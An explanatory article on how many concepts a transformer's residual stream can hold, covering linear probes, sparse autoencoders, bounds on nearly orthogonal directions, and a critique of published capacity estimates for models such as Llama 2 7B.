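# How many concepts a transformer's residual stream can hold: supervised concept directions and sparse autoencoder features

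## What are concept directions, probes and sparse autoencoder features?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network changes this vector in turn. Researchers call these vectors activations, and they often find that a concept such as "the text is in French" corresponds to a direction, meaning that activations from French text lie further along it than activations from other text. Researchers find such directions in two main ways. A supervised probe is a classifier that learns to detect one named concept from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns many directions from unlabelled activations. Researchers have not settled how many concepts one vector can hold at once, partly because they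 use the word "capacity" for several different counts.

### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the vector that each token carries through the network. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector it started with) and the outputs of all earlier layers. No computation happens in the stream itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

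The individual coordinates of this vector are not special, because if we rotated the whole space and the weight matrices to match, the model would behave exactly the same. This is one reason researchers look for concepts along arbitrary directions instead of inspecting the coordinates one by one.

The number of dimensions is the width, d. It is 768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026). Google's three Gemma 2 models have widths from 2,304 to 4,608 (*Gemma 2*, 2024). Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has a width of 4,096, and the one with 405 billion has a width of 16,384 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) carry several vectors of width d side by side and mix them between layers, but each layer still receives a single input of width d.

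The residual stream has only a few thousand dimensions to carry the outputs of many more neurons. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network encodes. The value of feature i on a given input is z_i, which is 0 if the property is absent, 1 if it is fully present, and in between if it is weak. There are m features in total, and k of them are non-zero on a given input. Theorists usually assume that k is far smaller than m, since any one passage is about very few of the things a text could be about.

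The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the activation x is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value:

x = Σ z_i a_i

The vector a_i is the representation vector of feature i, the direction that the network adds to the stream when the feature is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that researchers often run two separate claims together under this one name. Linear representation is the equation above, and it concerns how the network writes features. Linear accessibility concerns how a later layer, or a researcher, can get them back. It requires for each feature a readout vector b_i whose product with the activation gives the feature's value to within a tolerance ε, here the largest error allowed:

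|b_i·x − z_i| < ε

If linear representation holds, a researcher can insert a concept by adding its representation vector to the stream, which is the basis of steering. If linear accessibility holds, a researcher can detect the concept with a linear probe, and a neuron in the next layer can respond to it in a single step.

### Signal and interference

Substituting the sum for x in the product b_i·x, and taking the term for feature i out of the sum, gives the readout equation:

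b_i·x = z_i (b_i·a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i·a_j)

The first term is the signal, and the second is interference, the part of the readout that comes from other active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calls this interference cross-talk and adds a third term for the part of the activation that the listed features don't explain. A readout is exact on every input when b_i·a_i equals 1 and b_i·a_j equals 0 for every other feature j. Because these conditions compare a feature's readout vector with the representation vectors, they don't require the representation vectors to be orthogonal to each other.

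An example in two dimensions makes the difference visible. Let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their product is 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53 degrees. Now take the readout vectors b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25). The four products that matter are:

| | a_cat = (1, 0) | a_happy = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| b_cat = (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
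| b_happy = (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 |

The readouts b_cat and b_happy recover the exact strength of each concept. For example, a text that is fully about a cat and half happy has the activation (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4). Its dot product with b_cat is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, and its dot product with b_happy is 0.5.

If a researcher instead reads "cat" along its own representation vector, a_cat, the half-happy cat text scores 1.3 rather than 1, and a fully happy text with no cat in it scores 0.6 rather than 0. The exact readout, b_cat, avoids these errors but can magnify noise by up to a quarter, because its length is 1.25 and a_cat's is 1.

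This remedy fails once there are more features than dimensions. To read out all m features exactly, the table of products would have to be the m-by-m identity matrix, which has rank m. But the table is a product of two matrices whose shared dimension is d, so its rank is at most d. When m is larger than d, every linear readout therefore has some interference. Researchers use the term superposition for a network representing more features than it has dimensions by letting their vectors overlap.

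Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, two features in one dimension with representation vectors 1 and −1, so the activation is the single number z_1 − z_2. Linear representation holds perfectly, yet the best linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A readout that also sets negative results to zero does much better, because it fails only when both features are present. If each feature is independently present in 1% of texts, this readout explains about 99% of the variance. Linear representation can therefore hold where linear accessibility fails, so a linear probe's poor score does not prove that a concept is missing from the activation.

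### How probes find a direction

In a trained network nobody knows the vectors a_i and b_i in advance. The usual supervised method starts from a set of texts that people have labelled as having the concept or lacking it, and records the activation for each. Logistic regression then fits a vector w and a constant c so that the formula

probability of the concept = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c)))

comes out high for the texts with the concept and low for the rest. The vector w is a readout vector, since detection consists of multiplying it with the activation. Its scale differs from that of b_i, because w·x + c estimates log-odds and not the feature's value.

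In the two-dimensional example, suppose we train such a probe on four texts, one for each combination of cat or no cat with happy or not happy. Their activations are (0, 0) for neither, (1, 0) for cat only, (0.6, 0.8) for happy only and (1.6, 0.8) for both. The line that separates the cat texts from the others with the widest gap is perpendicular to (1, −0.75), which is the direction of b_cat. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights converges to this direction whenever a line can separate the groups. Because "happy" varied independently of "cat" in the sample, training cancelled its effect on the probe's output.

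Difference in means is simpler: average the activations of the texts with the concept, average those of the texts without it, and subtract. For a feature that takes only the values 0 and 1, the linear representation equation shows what comes out:

mean with − mean without = a_i + Σ_{j≠i} (mean of z_j with − mean of z_j without) a_j

If every other feature is equally common in the two groups, the sum is zero and the method returns the representation vector. For the four texts above, the means are (1.3, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.4), and their difference is (1, 0), which is a_cat. If instead 80% of the cat texts and only 30% of the others are happy, the difference also includes half of a_happy and becomes (1.3, 0.4). A variant that Shi and colleagues describe subtracts the overall mean from the mean of the texts with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this gives a shorter vector in the same direction.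 Both versions miss a property that changes the spread of the activations but not their mean.

So the two supervised methods can return different directions from the same labels without either being wrong. On the balanced sample, logistic regression gives the direction to use for detecting the concept, and difference in means gives the direction to add to the activations. Neither method corrects for a badly chosen sample. If every cat text in the training data is happy and no other text is, both methods return the direction (1.6, 0.8), which gives a happy text without a cat the same score as an unhappy text with one.

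A good probe shows that a concept can be read from the activation. Shi and colleagues hold that only an intervention, such as changing the activation and observing the output, can show whether the network uses the concept. They note that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from a network with random, untrained weights.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A probe can only find what somebody thought to label. An SAE learns its directions by rebuilding activations, and it needs no list of concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a value for each of its units, or latents:

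f_j(x) = ReLU(w_j·x + c_j)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of one vector v_j per latent, plus a constant vector v_0:

x̂ = v_0 + Σ f_j(x) v_j

Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to minimise the average, over a very large number of activations, of the loss

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_j(x) |v_j|

The decoder vectors form the dictionary, which usually contains many more vectors than the stream has dimensions. Apart from the constant, the decoder formula has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with f_j in place of the feature value and v_j in place of the representation vector. The encoder weights w_j serve as a readout vector. An SAE therefore learns both a representation vector and a readout vector for each latent, and the two can point in different directions. This difference had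 caused some confusion about which set of weights holds the "true" features. Garg and colleagues argue that the question has no single answer, because a feature has both vectors. Templeton and colleagues call the latents "features", a common usage that presupposes that the latents match the network's own features.

The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. This term alone would leave the dictionary undetermined, because a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. The second term, the sparsity penalty, favours solutions with few active latents. Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The third vector can rebuild it alone with a value of 1, at a penalty of λ. The first two can rebuild it together with values of 0.6 and 0.8, at a higher penalty of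 1.4λ. The penalty includes the length |v_j| because training could otherwise reduce it by making the latent values tiny and the decoder vectors long.

The penalty also distorts the latent values. Consider one latent with a decoder vector of length 1, and let s be the amount of that vector in the activation. Minimising (s − f)² + λf gives f = s − λ/2 when s exceeds λ/2, and f = 0 otherwise. Amounts up to λ/2 become zero, which produces the sparsity, but larger amounts come out too low by λ/2. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest latent values on each input. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and leave values above it unchanged.

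All these encoders compute their latents in one pass, which can reliably recover the right latents only when the dictionary vectors overlap little. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared four one-pass designs with one that selects latents step by step, subtracting each latent's contribution before selecting the next. The one-pass designs learned dictionaries with less overlap. The main comparison used images of handwritten digits, so the size of the effect in a language model is uncertain, but the result is a reason to expect that SAEs will have trouble with concepts whose representation vectors lie close together.

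### Four meanings of capacity

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that different authors mean by "capacity". Comparing probes with SAEs requires distinguishing four counts.

The number of directions that fit depends on the width and on how much overlap is allowed between any two directions, not on the text or the model's training. A plane has room for two directions at right angles, or for three at 120 degrees to each other if an overlap of 0.5 in absolute value is allowed.

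The number of concepts that can be read out together is a stricter count, because interference from several active features adds up. If the three features in the plane are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no readout, linear or not, can distinguish that text from one in which all three are absent. This count depends on k, the tolerance ε and whether the readout is linear. For linear readouts, Garg and colleagues prove that the required width grows almost as the square of k.

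To count the concepts that a probe can separate, we test them one at a time on the texts in a labelled sample. This count can exceed the number of features. In the cat-and-happy plane, the activation holds only two features, but a probe can perfectly separate "more cat than happy" with the readout b_cat − b_happy. Every other weighted comparison of the two features is also perfectly separable.

Researchers choose the number of latents in a dictionary before training. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the same layer of the same model. The number of latents can differ from the number of features the layer represents, because several latents may each represent part of one feature and some latents may never become active.

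## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space of a given width?

Here, a direction is a vector of length 1, and the overlap of two directions is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) calls two vectors ε-almost orthogonal if their overlap lies between −ε and ε, and asks how many vectors can fit in a space if every pair meets this condition. A tolerance ε of 0.1 allows angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows angles within about half a degree of 90.

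If the tolerance is zero, the directions must be exactly orthogonal, and a space of width d holds exactly d of them. Mutually orthogonal directions are linearly independent, because if a weighted sum of them is zero, taking the dot product of that sum with any one direction shows that the direction's weight is zero. A space of width d can contain at most d linearly independent vectors.

A space of width d holds d exactly orthogonal directions, and fitting one more requires very little overlap when d is large. The corners of a regular simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) give d + 1 directions, and any two of them overlap by −1/d, which is 0.00024 in absolute value at a width of 4,096. The best arrangements are hard to find even for slightly larger sets. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (2018) determines the smallest possible overlap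 in wide spaces for 1, 2, 3, 7 and 23 extra directions, using a connection to sets of lines that all meet at the same angle.

### The overlap that no arrangement can avoid

Suppose that m directions share a space of width d, with m larger than d. We can write all their dot products in an m-by-m table, the Gram matrix, which has ones on its diagonal. Its rank is at most d, so at most d of its eigenvalues differ from zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is m. The sum of their squares is smallest when d of them equal m/d and the rest are zero, and it is then m²/d. This sum of squares also equals the sum of all squared entries in the table. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves the total-overlap bound:

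Σ_{i≠j} (a_i·a_j)² ≥ m(m − d)/d

The table has m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal, and the largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average one. This gives the Welch bound:

largest |a_i·a_j| ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two bounds with five directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The directions' squared overlaps add up to 7.5, the minimum for five directions in a plane, but directions two corners apart overlap by 0.81 in absolute value, well above the Welch bound of 0.61.

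When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound approaches 1/√d, which is 0.0156 at a width of 4,096. For tolerances below 1/√d, we can solve the bound for m:

m ≤ d(1 − ε²) / (1 − dε²)

At a tolerance of 0.01, therefore, fewer than 7,000 directions fit in a space of width 4,096. Alon (2009) proves the same inequality as a lemma about matrix rank in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*. The inequality implies that fewer than 2d directions fit at a tolerance of 1/√(2d). The exponential numbers of directions mentioned in discussions of superposition are possible only at tolerances above 1/√d.

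### Counting with random directions

Above that threshold, choosing directions at random is enough to obtain exponentially many. Garg and colleagues give the standard argument for vectors whose coordinates are all 1/√d or −1/√d, with a fair coin deciding each sign. Every such vector has length 1. The overlap of two of them is an average of d independent values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√d. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values is likely to stray from its mean, gives

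P(|overlap| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair breaks the tolerance is at most the sum of the chances for the individual pairs (the union bound), which is less than m² exp(−dε²/2). If this number is at most 1, the coin flips have some chance of producing a set without a bad pair, so such a set must exist. A space of width d therefore has room for at least

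m = exp(dε²/4)

directions, rounded down. The count depends only on the product dε², so doubling the tolerance has the same effect as quadrupling the width. The table shows what this argument guarantees (our arithmetic). Where the formula gives fewer than d directions, the table shows d, since orthogonal directions are then the better choice.

| Width d | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
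| 768 | 768 | 768 | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 16,384 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁷¹ |

Accounts of superposition often derive this growth from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. The lemma states that a linear map can take any m points into a space whose width is proportional to (log m)/δ², while changing each squared distance by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. To get nearly orthogonal directions from it, we take m orthogonal unit vectors in m dimensions, together with the origin. After the mapping, their squared lengths are within δ of 1, and the squared distances between them are within 2δ of 2. A dot product is half of the two squared lengths minus the squared distance:

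u·v = (|u|² + |v|² − |u − v|²)/2

The mapped vectors therefore have dot products of at most 2δ in absolute value, and rescaling them to length 1 changes this only slightly. The lemma preserves the distances between any points, which is more than counting nearly orthogonal directions requires. Luisto remarks that such results tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions, and the first row of the table is an example.

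### How much do random directions overlap?

How many nearly orthogonal directions fit depends on which pairs we look at. In a space of width d, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, however many directions there are. In a large set of m random directions, each direction overlaps with its nearest neighbour, the one it overlaps with most, by roughly √(2 ln m / d). The worst pair in the whole set overlaps by roughly √(4 ln m / d). We calculated the values below ourselves, using the exact distribution of the angle between two random directions.

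| Random directions | Width d | Typical pair | Nearest neighbour, on average | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 32,000 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.095 |
| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.083 | 0.12 |

The first row has the dimensions of SynthSAEBench, a synthetic model for testing sparse autoencoders. The directions in SynthSAEBench itself have an average nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.14. The last row has about 600 million times as many directions in less than 11 times the width, yet its nearest neighbours overlap less, because the formulas depend directly on the width but only on the logarithm of the number of directions. A test with a few thousand directions in a narrow space can therefore involve more overlap than a wide model with trillions of features would.

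### Is random placement close to the best possible?

Random directions come close to the minimum total squared overlap when they greatly outnumber the dimensions. The squared overlap of two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so the expected total over all ordered pairs of m directions is m(m − 1)/d. The minimum possible total is m(m − d)/d. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the expected random total exceeds the minimum by only 0.4%.

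A cap-packing argument does not prove that random placement minimises the overlap of the worst pair. The argument draws a cap on the sphere around each direction, containing everything that overlaps with it too much. If m such caps had to be disjoint, the smallest possible tolerance would be about √(2 ln m / d), which is the nearest-neighbour overlap of random directions. But the caps can intersect, because the argument needs caps of radius θ, and two directions an angle θ apart are only sure to have disjoint caps up to radius θ/2.

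The large caps do give a guarantee in the other direction. Suppose we choose vectors of random signs one at a time, and skip any that overlaps with an earlier choice by ε or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, each choice rules out at most a fraction 2 exp(−dε²/2) of all sign vectors. We can therefore continue until we have at least

m = ½ exp(dε²/2)

directions, which is half the square of the earlier count. Alon mentions this as a variant of the Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory. At a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.1, it raises the guarantee from 28,000 directions to about 390 million.

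An algebraic construction fits even more directions at that tolerance. It uses a number system with exactly 64 elements in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division work as usual. The 4,096 coordinates form a 64-by-64 grid, with one column for each input x and one row for each output y. Each polynomial of degree at most 6 gives a vector with 1/8 in the 64 cells on its graph and 0 everywhere else. This vector has length 1, because 64 × (1/8)² = 1. Two different polynomials agree on at most 6 inputs, so their vectors overlap by at most 6/64, or about 0.094. Each polynomial has seven coefficients with 64 possible values each, so there are 64⁷, or about 4.4 trillion, directions. Among as many random directions, the largest overlap between any two would be about 0.16 (our arithmetic).

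Polynomials have this advantage only at small tolerances. At a tolerance of 0.2, polynomials of degree up to 12 give 3 × 10²³ directions in the same space, while choosing sign vectors one at a time gives at least 10³⁵.

How much further could a cleverer arrangement go? A theorem that Alon first proved in 2003 sets a limit. If m directions overlap by at most ε, and ε lies between 1/√m and 1/2, then

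d ≥ c · log m / (ε² log(1/ε))

for some fixed positive constant c. Turned round, this means that m can be at most exp(dε² log(1/ε)/c). The exponent has the same form as the one for random directions, apart from the constant and the factor log(1/ε), which is 2.3 at a tolerance of 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01.

The proof builds on the rank lemma, which is strong only when the overlaps are tiny. Alon shrinks them by raising every entry of the Gram matrix to a power p. The diagonal entries stay at 1, and an overlap of ε becomes ε^p. The rank increases, but at most to N, the number of ways to choose p items from d with repetition. When p is large enough that ε^p is below 1/√m, the lemma implies that the rank is more than m/2, so m can be at most about 2N.

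This describes how the limit scales but doesn't give its value. For a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.1, we calculate that the argument rules out only sets of more than about 10²²⁰ directions. It doesn't determine whether sets between that size and the 4.4 trillion directions built from polynomials can exist.

Random placement is therefore nearly optimal only in a weak sense. For a given number of directions, the best arrangement reduces the worst overlap by at most a factor of order √log(1/ε) compared with random placement. But for a given tolerance, the same factor appears in an exponent, so it can raise the number of directions from thousands to trillions. The polynomials achieve this gain for tolerances of a few times 1/√d. Alon's theorem does not settle whether any arrangement can achieve it for larger tolerances.

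The theorem also covers matrices that are not symmetric, such as the dot products of readout vectors with representation vectors, which makes it useful for the separate question of how many values a network can read out at once. *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (Malykhin, 2024) treats the same problem as one of how closely a matrix of limited rank can match the identity matrix in every entry.

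### An estimate for trained models

All these counts require a tolerance, ε, which geometry alone doesn't determine. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) proposes measuring it in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors with which tokens enter the first layer. The method computes the overlap of every pair of embeddings in a model and sets ε to the mean plus two standard deviations. Guha reasons that pairs above this threshold, such as "cat" and "cats", overlap because they are related, and that pairs below it overlap by accident. The threshold would then show how much accidental overlap the model tolerates. Guha expects the tolerance to hold for features as well, because embeddings and features share the same space and every layer reads that space through dot products.

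The models Guha measured fall into two groups. In one, ε is above 0.2 and the average overlap is far from zero. Nearly all of these models use the same matrix for the embeddings and for predicting the next token. Guha doesn't calculate a capacity for this group. In the other group, ε is below 0.1. For example, ε is 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

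To estimate how many directions this tolerance allows, Guha first fitted the formula m = exp(dε²/C) to random vectors. For each combination of m and d, Guha drew 1,000 random sets and kept the one whose worst pair overlapped least. The best fit was C ≈ 3.03, which gives 277 directions for Llama 2 7B. Since this is far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens, Guha concludes that trained vectors are packed much more tightly than random ones.

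The next experiment therefore optimised the vectors. It started from random directions and adjusted them for 5,000 steps to reduce the sum of all overlaps raised to a power between 40 and 60, a sum that the largest overlaps dominate. The sets had 2,000 to 32,000 vectors, in widths from 32 to 4,096. A formula with ln m fitted the results badly, with an average error of 975%. Replacing ln m by ln(m/d) reduced the error to 7.9%:

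ε = √(C ln(m/d) / d), or m = d · exp(dε²/C), with C ≈ 1.29

A version with four fitted constants had an error of 5.4%. Guha used this version for the individual models, and it gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. Guha calls this number the model's representational capacity and describes it as an upper bound.

Guha hypothesises that features tolerate the same overlap as embeddings, but notes that normalisation between layers or the learned weights could impose other constraints. The threshold of two standard deviations is a rule of thumb, and the count is extremely sensitive to it. At a width of 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 raises the count from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha therefore considers the absolute numbers unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models. Guha also cautions that room for 40 million directions doesn't mean that the model has learned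 40 million features or could use them.

### Do embeddings pack better than random directions?

Comparing 277 directions with 32,000 tokens doesn't support Guha's conclusion, because the random-vector formula requires every pair to stay within the tolerance of 0.0645, and many pairs of token embeddings exceed it. The tolerance is the mean overlap plus two standard deviations, so if the overlaps are roughly normally distributed, about 2.3% of the 512 million pairs, or about 12 million, exceed it. Among 32,000 random directions of the same width, only about 19,000 pairs would overlap by more than 0.0645 in absolute value (our arithmetic).

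The overlap between random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so Guha's statistic, the mean plus two standard deviations, is 2/√d, or 0.031 at a width of 4,096. The value for Llama 2 7B is about twice as high, so its embeddings overlap more than random directions do. The value for random directions is the same whether there are a thousand or a trillion of them, so we cannot use this statistic to bound how many directions fit.

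Guha's own description of the embeddings, as random starting vectors that training has changed only modestly, fits these numbers better than the claim that training found an unusually tight packing. This holds even if we exclude pairs above the threshold, as Guha might propose because related tokens are supposed to overlap. We would have to exclude such pairs from the random directions too, and most of the remaining random pairs still overlap less than the embedding pairs do.

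The same holds for other models. The widths, tolerances and capacities in the table are from Guha, and we calculated the column for random directions.

| Model | Width d | Guha's ε | Same statistic for random directions | Guha's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 481,000 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 4,096 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 1.8 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 40 million |
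| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.070 | 0.031 | 133 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 44 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 122 billion |

In every model in Guha's low-overlap group, the overlap is at least 39% above the random value. The pattern is similar in the 13 older and smaller models that Luisto measured, including GPT-2 and several versions of BERT. The average overlap is positive in all 13, and the standard deviation is at least a third larger than that of random directions.

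The table also gives reason to doubt comparisons of capacity between models. Three of the models have a width of 4,096, and their capacities differ by a factor of 75 only because their embeddings overlap to different degrees. The formula gives a higher capacity when there is more overlap, so Mistral 7B has a far higher capacity than a model with more than 30 times as many parameters. Guha observes that wider models in the low-overlap group tend to have a smaller ε, and suggests that they may store fewer features more reliably, while leaving other explanations open. But ε for random directions also falls with width, from 0.044 at 2,048 dimensions to 0.016 at 16,384. Relative to that value, the 405-billion-parameter Llama has the most overlap of the six.

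Another problem with the figure of 40 million is that it extrapolates to more than 1,200 times the largest set in the data, which had 32,000 vectors. The error could be large, because Guha's two formulas fit the data almost equally well but give very different estimates for Llama 2 7B. The formula with four constants gives 40 million, and the formula with one constant gives 2.2 billion (our arithmetic).

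Neither number is an upper bound. Optimisation shows only how many directions one procedure fitted into the space, and a better arrangement may exist. At a width of 4,096, a construction using polynomials of degree at most 4 gives 64⁵, or about 1.07 billion, directions with overlaps of at most 4/64, or 0.0625. That is more than 25 times Guha's capacity for Llama 2 7B, at a slightly stricter tolerance.

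Embeddings may be the wrong place to look for the tolerance. Luisto points out that we shouldn't expect a model to minimise the overlap between its embeddings, since they have to represent similarities between tokens as well as differences. Even if a model stores meanings along nearly orthogonal directions, most embeddings will be mixtures of several such directions. For example, if two tokens each combine four equally strong features and have one in common, their embeddings overlap by 0.25 even when all the features are orthogonal.

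## How many active concepts can be read out at the same time?

Interference adds up over the active features, so directions that fit in a space can't always be read out together. At a width of 4,096, a construction based on polynomials gives 4.4 trillion directions, no two of which overlap by more than 6/64, or about 0.094. Suppose eleven features are active at full strength, and each overlaps by 6/64 with a twelfth feature, which is absent. The absent feature's readout along its own direction is then 66/64, or 1.03, about what it would be if that feature alone were active at full strength.

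The number of features that can be active at once for a given width depends on the kind of readout. Garg and colleagues consider m features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of which are active on any one input. The readout must return every feature's value with an error of at most ε on every such input.

| Readout | Width that is enough | Width that is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | order k·log(m/k) | at least 2k |
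| One fixed linear readout per feature | order k²·log m | order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) |

"Order" means up to a constant factor, which for linear readouts depends on ε. In both rows, the number of features m can grow exponentially with the width. Doubling the number of active features k roughly doubles the required width for sparse optimisation and roughly quadruples it for linear readouts.

### Sparse optimisation

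The upper bound in the first row is a classical result of compressed sensing, which Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho published in 2006. Their method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values that produces the activation x with the smallest sum of absolute values. The sparsity penalty of an SAE uses the same sum. For the activation (0.6, 0.8) and the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), both therefore favor the third feature alone. Reading along the three vectors would instead give 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three features would appear to be active.

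Basis pursuit exactly recovers every combination of k active features if the representation vectors have a suitable property, such as restricted isometry. Restricted isometry means that every sum of a few of the vectors has nearly the length it would have if they were orthogonal. Random vectors with enough dimensions have this property with high probability.

No readout, linear or nonlinear, can always recover k active features from fewer than 2k dimensions if the feature values can be any numbers in the range. Any 2k vectors in a narrower space are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero, with weights that are not all zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different inputs, each with at most k active features, that produce the same activation.

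Naming 100 active features out of a million takes about 1,470 bits, and 4,096 coordinates could carry that many even if each had only two distinguishable values (our arithmetic). The amount of information is therefore not the obstacle for linear readouts. But basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, while a linear probe or a neuron in the next layer computes one dot product with fixed weights. Garg and colleagues call recovery under this restriction "linear compressed sensing".

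### Why order k² log m dimensions are enough

The proof gives each feature a representation vector a_i of random signs, as in the count of nearly orthogonal directions. If μ is the largest overlap we allow, the chance that any pair exceeds it is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2), as before. This chance is at most δ if the width is

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

Garg and colleagues then read each feature along its own representation vector, so b_i = a_i. Because a_i has length 1, the readout is

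a_i·x = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (a_i·a_j)

At most k terms of the sum differ from zero. Each of them is smaller than μ in absolute value, since no feature value exceeds 1 in absolute value. The total error is therefore less than kμ, and choosing μ = ε/k keeps it below ε. A proof of existence needs only some chance of success, so we can let δ approach 1, which gives

d = 4k² ln m / ε²

The required width grows with k² because each overlap must be k times smaller when k features are active, while the overlap of random directions shrinks only with the square root of the width. Once the random signs have produced a good set of vectors, the guarantee holds for every combination of k features.

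### Why linear readouts need almost that many

Readout vectors that differ from the representation vectors might do better, but not by much. To show this, Garg and colleagues consider arbitrary representation vectors a_j and readout vectors b_i, and arrange their products b_i·a_j in an m-by-m table. The table's rank is at most d. Each diagonal entry must lie within ε of 1, because feature i may be the only active feature. No k of the other entries in row i may add up to ε or more in absolute value, because those k features may be active when feature i is absent.

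The proof needs a row that breaks this second condition, and any row with 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value does. By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of these entries have the same sign, so a text that activates those k features produces an interference of more than ε.

By Alon's theorem, a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. Applied to the whole table of interference between features, the theorem guarantees only one large off-diagonal entry. Garg and colleagues therefore apply it to every smaller table formed by keeping the rows and columns of r = m/(4k + 1) of the m features. With a million features and k = 30, r is about 8,260. If the width is below a constant times (k²/log k)·log(m/k), every set of r features includes at least one pair in which one feature interferes with the other by more than ε/k.

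Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, turns this into a minimum number of interfering pairs. In the graph, each feature is a point, and a line joins any two features that interfere by more than ε/k. Any r points then have at least one line among them. Under this condition, the number of lines is smallest when the points are split into r − 1 groups of nearly equal size, with a line between every two points in the same group. There are therefore at least m²/(2r) − m/2 interfering pairs, which is 60 million for k = 30.

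Each line stands for at least one large entry in the table. Sharing these entries among m rows gives an average of at least

m/(2r) − 1/2 = (4k + 1)/2 − 1/2 = 2k

large entries per row, so at least one row has 2k of them, and that row breaks the condition. The width therefore can't be below a constant times (k²/log k)·log(m/k).

The theorem requires ε to exceed k^(3/2)·√5/√m. With m = 1,000,000 features and a tolerance of ε = 0.5, this holds for k up to 36. The constant in the width bound comes from Alon's theorem, and nobody has worked it out for this purpose, so the result shows how the width must grow but doesn't give a maximum k for a particular model.

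### The worst case at a width of 4,096

For a million features, a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.5, solving the upper bound d = 4k² ln m / ε² for k gives 4.3, so random directions guarantee a correct readout for only 4 active features. Under the same formula, guaranteeing 100 requires 2.2 million dimensions, more than twice as many as giving each feature its own dimension.

Polynomials of degree at most 3 also raise the number of active features guaranteed to be readable at once from 4 to 10. At a width of 4,096, they give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, directions that overlap by at most 3/64. Ten active features then cause an error of at most 30/64, or about 0.47 (our arithmetic).

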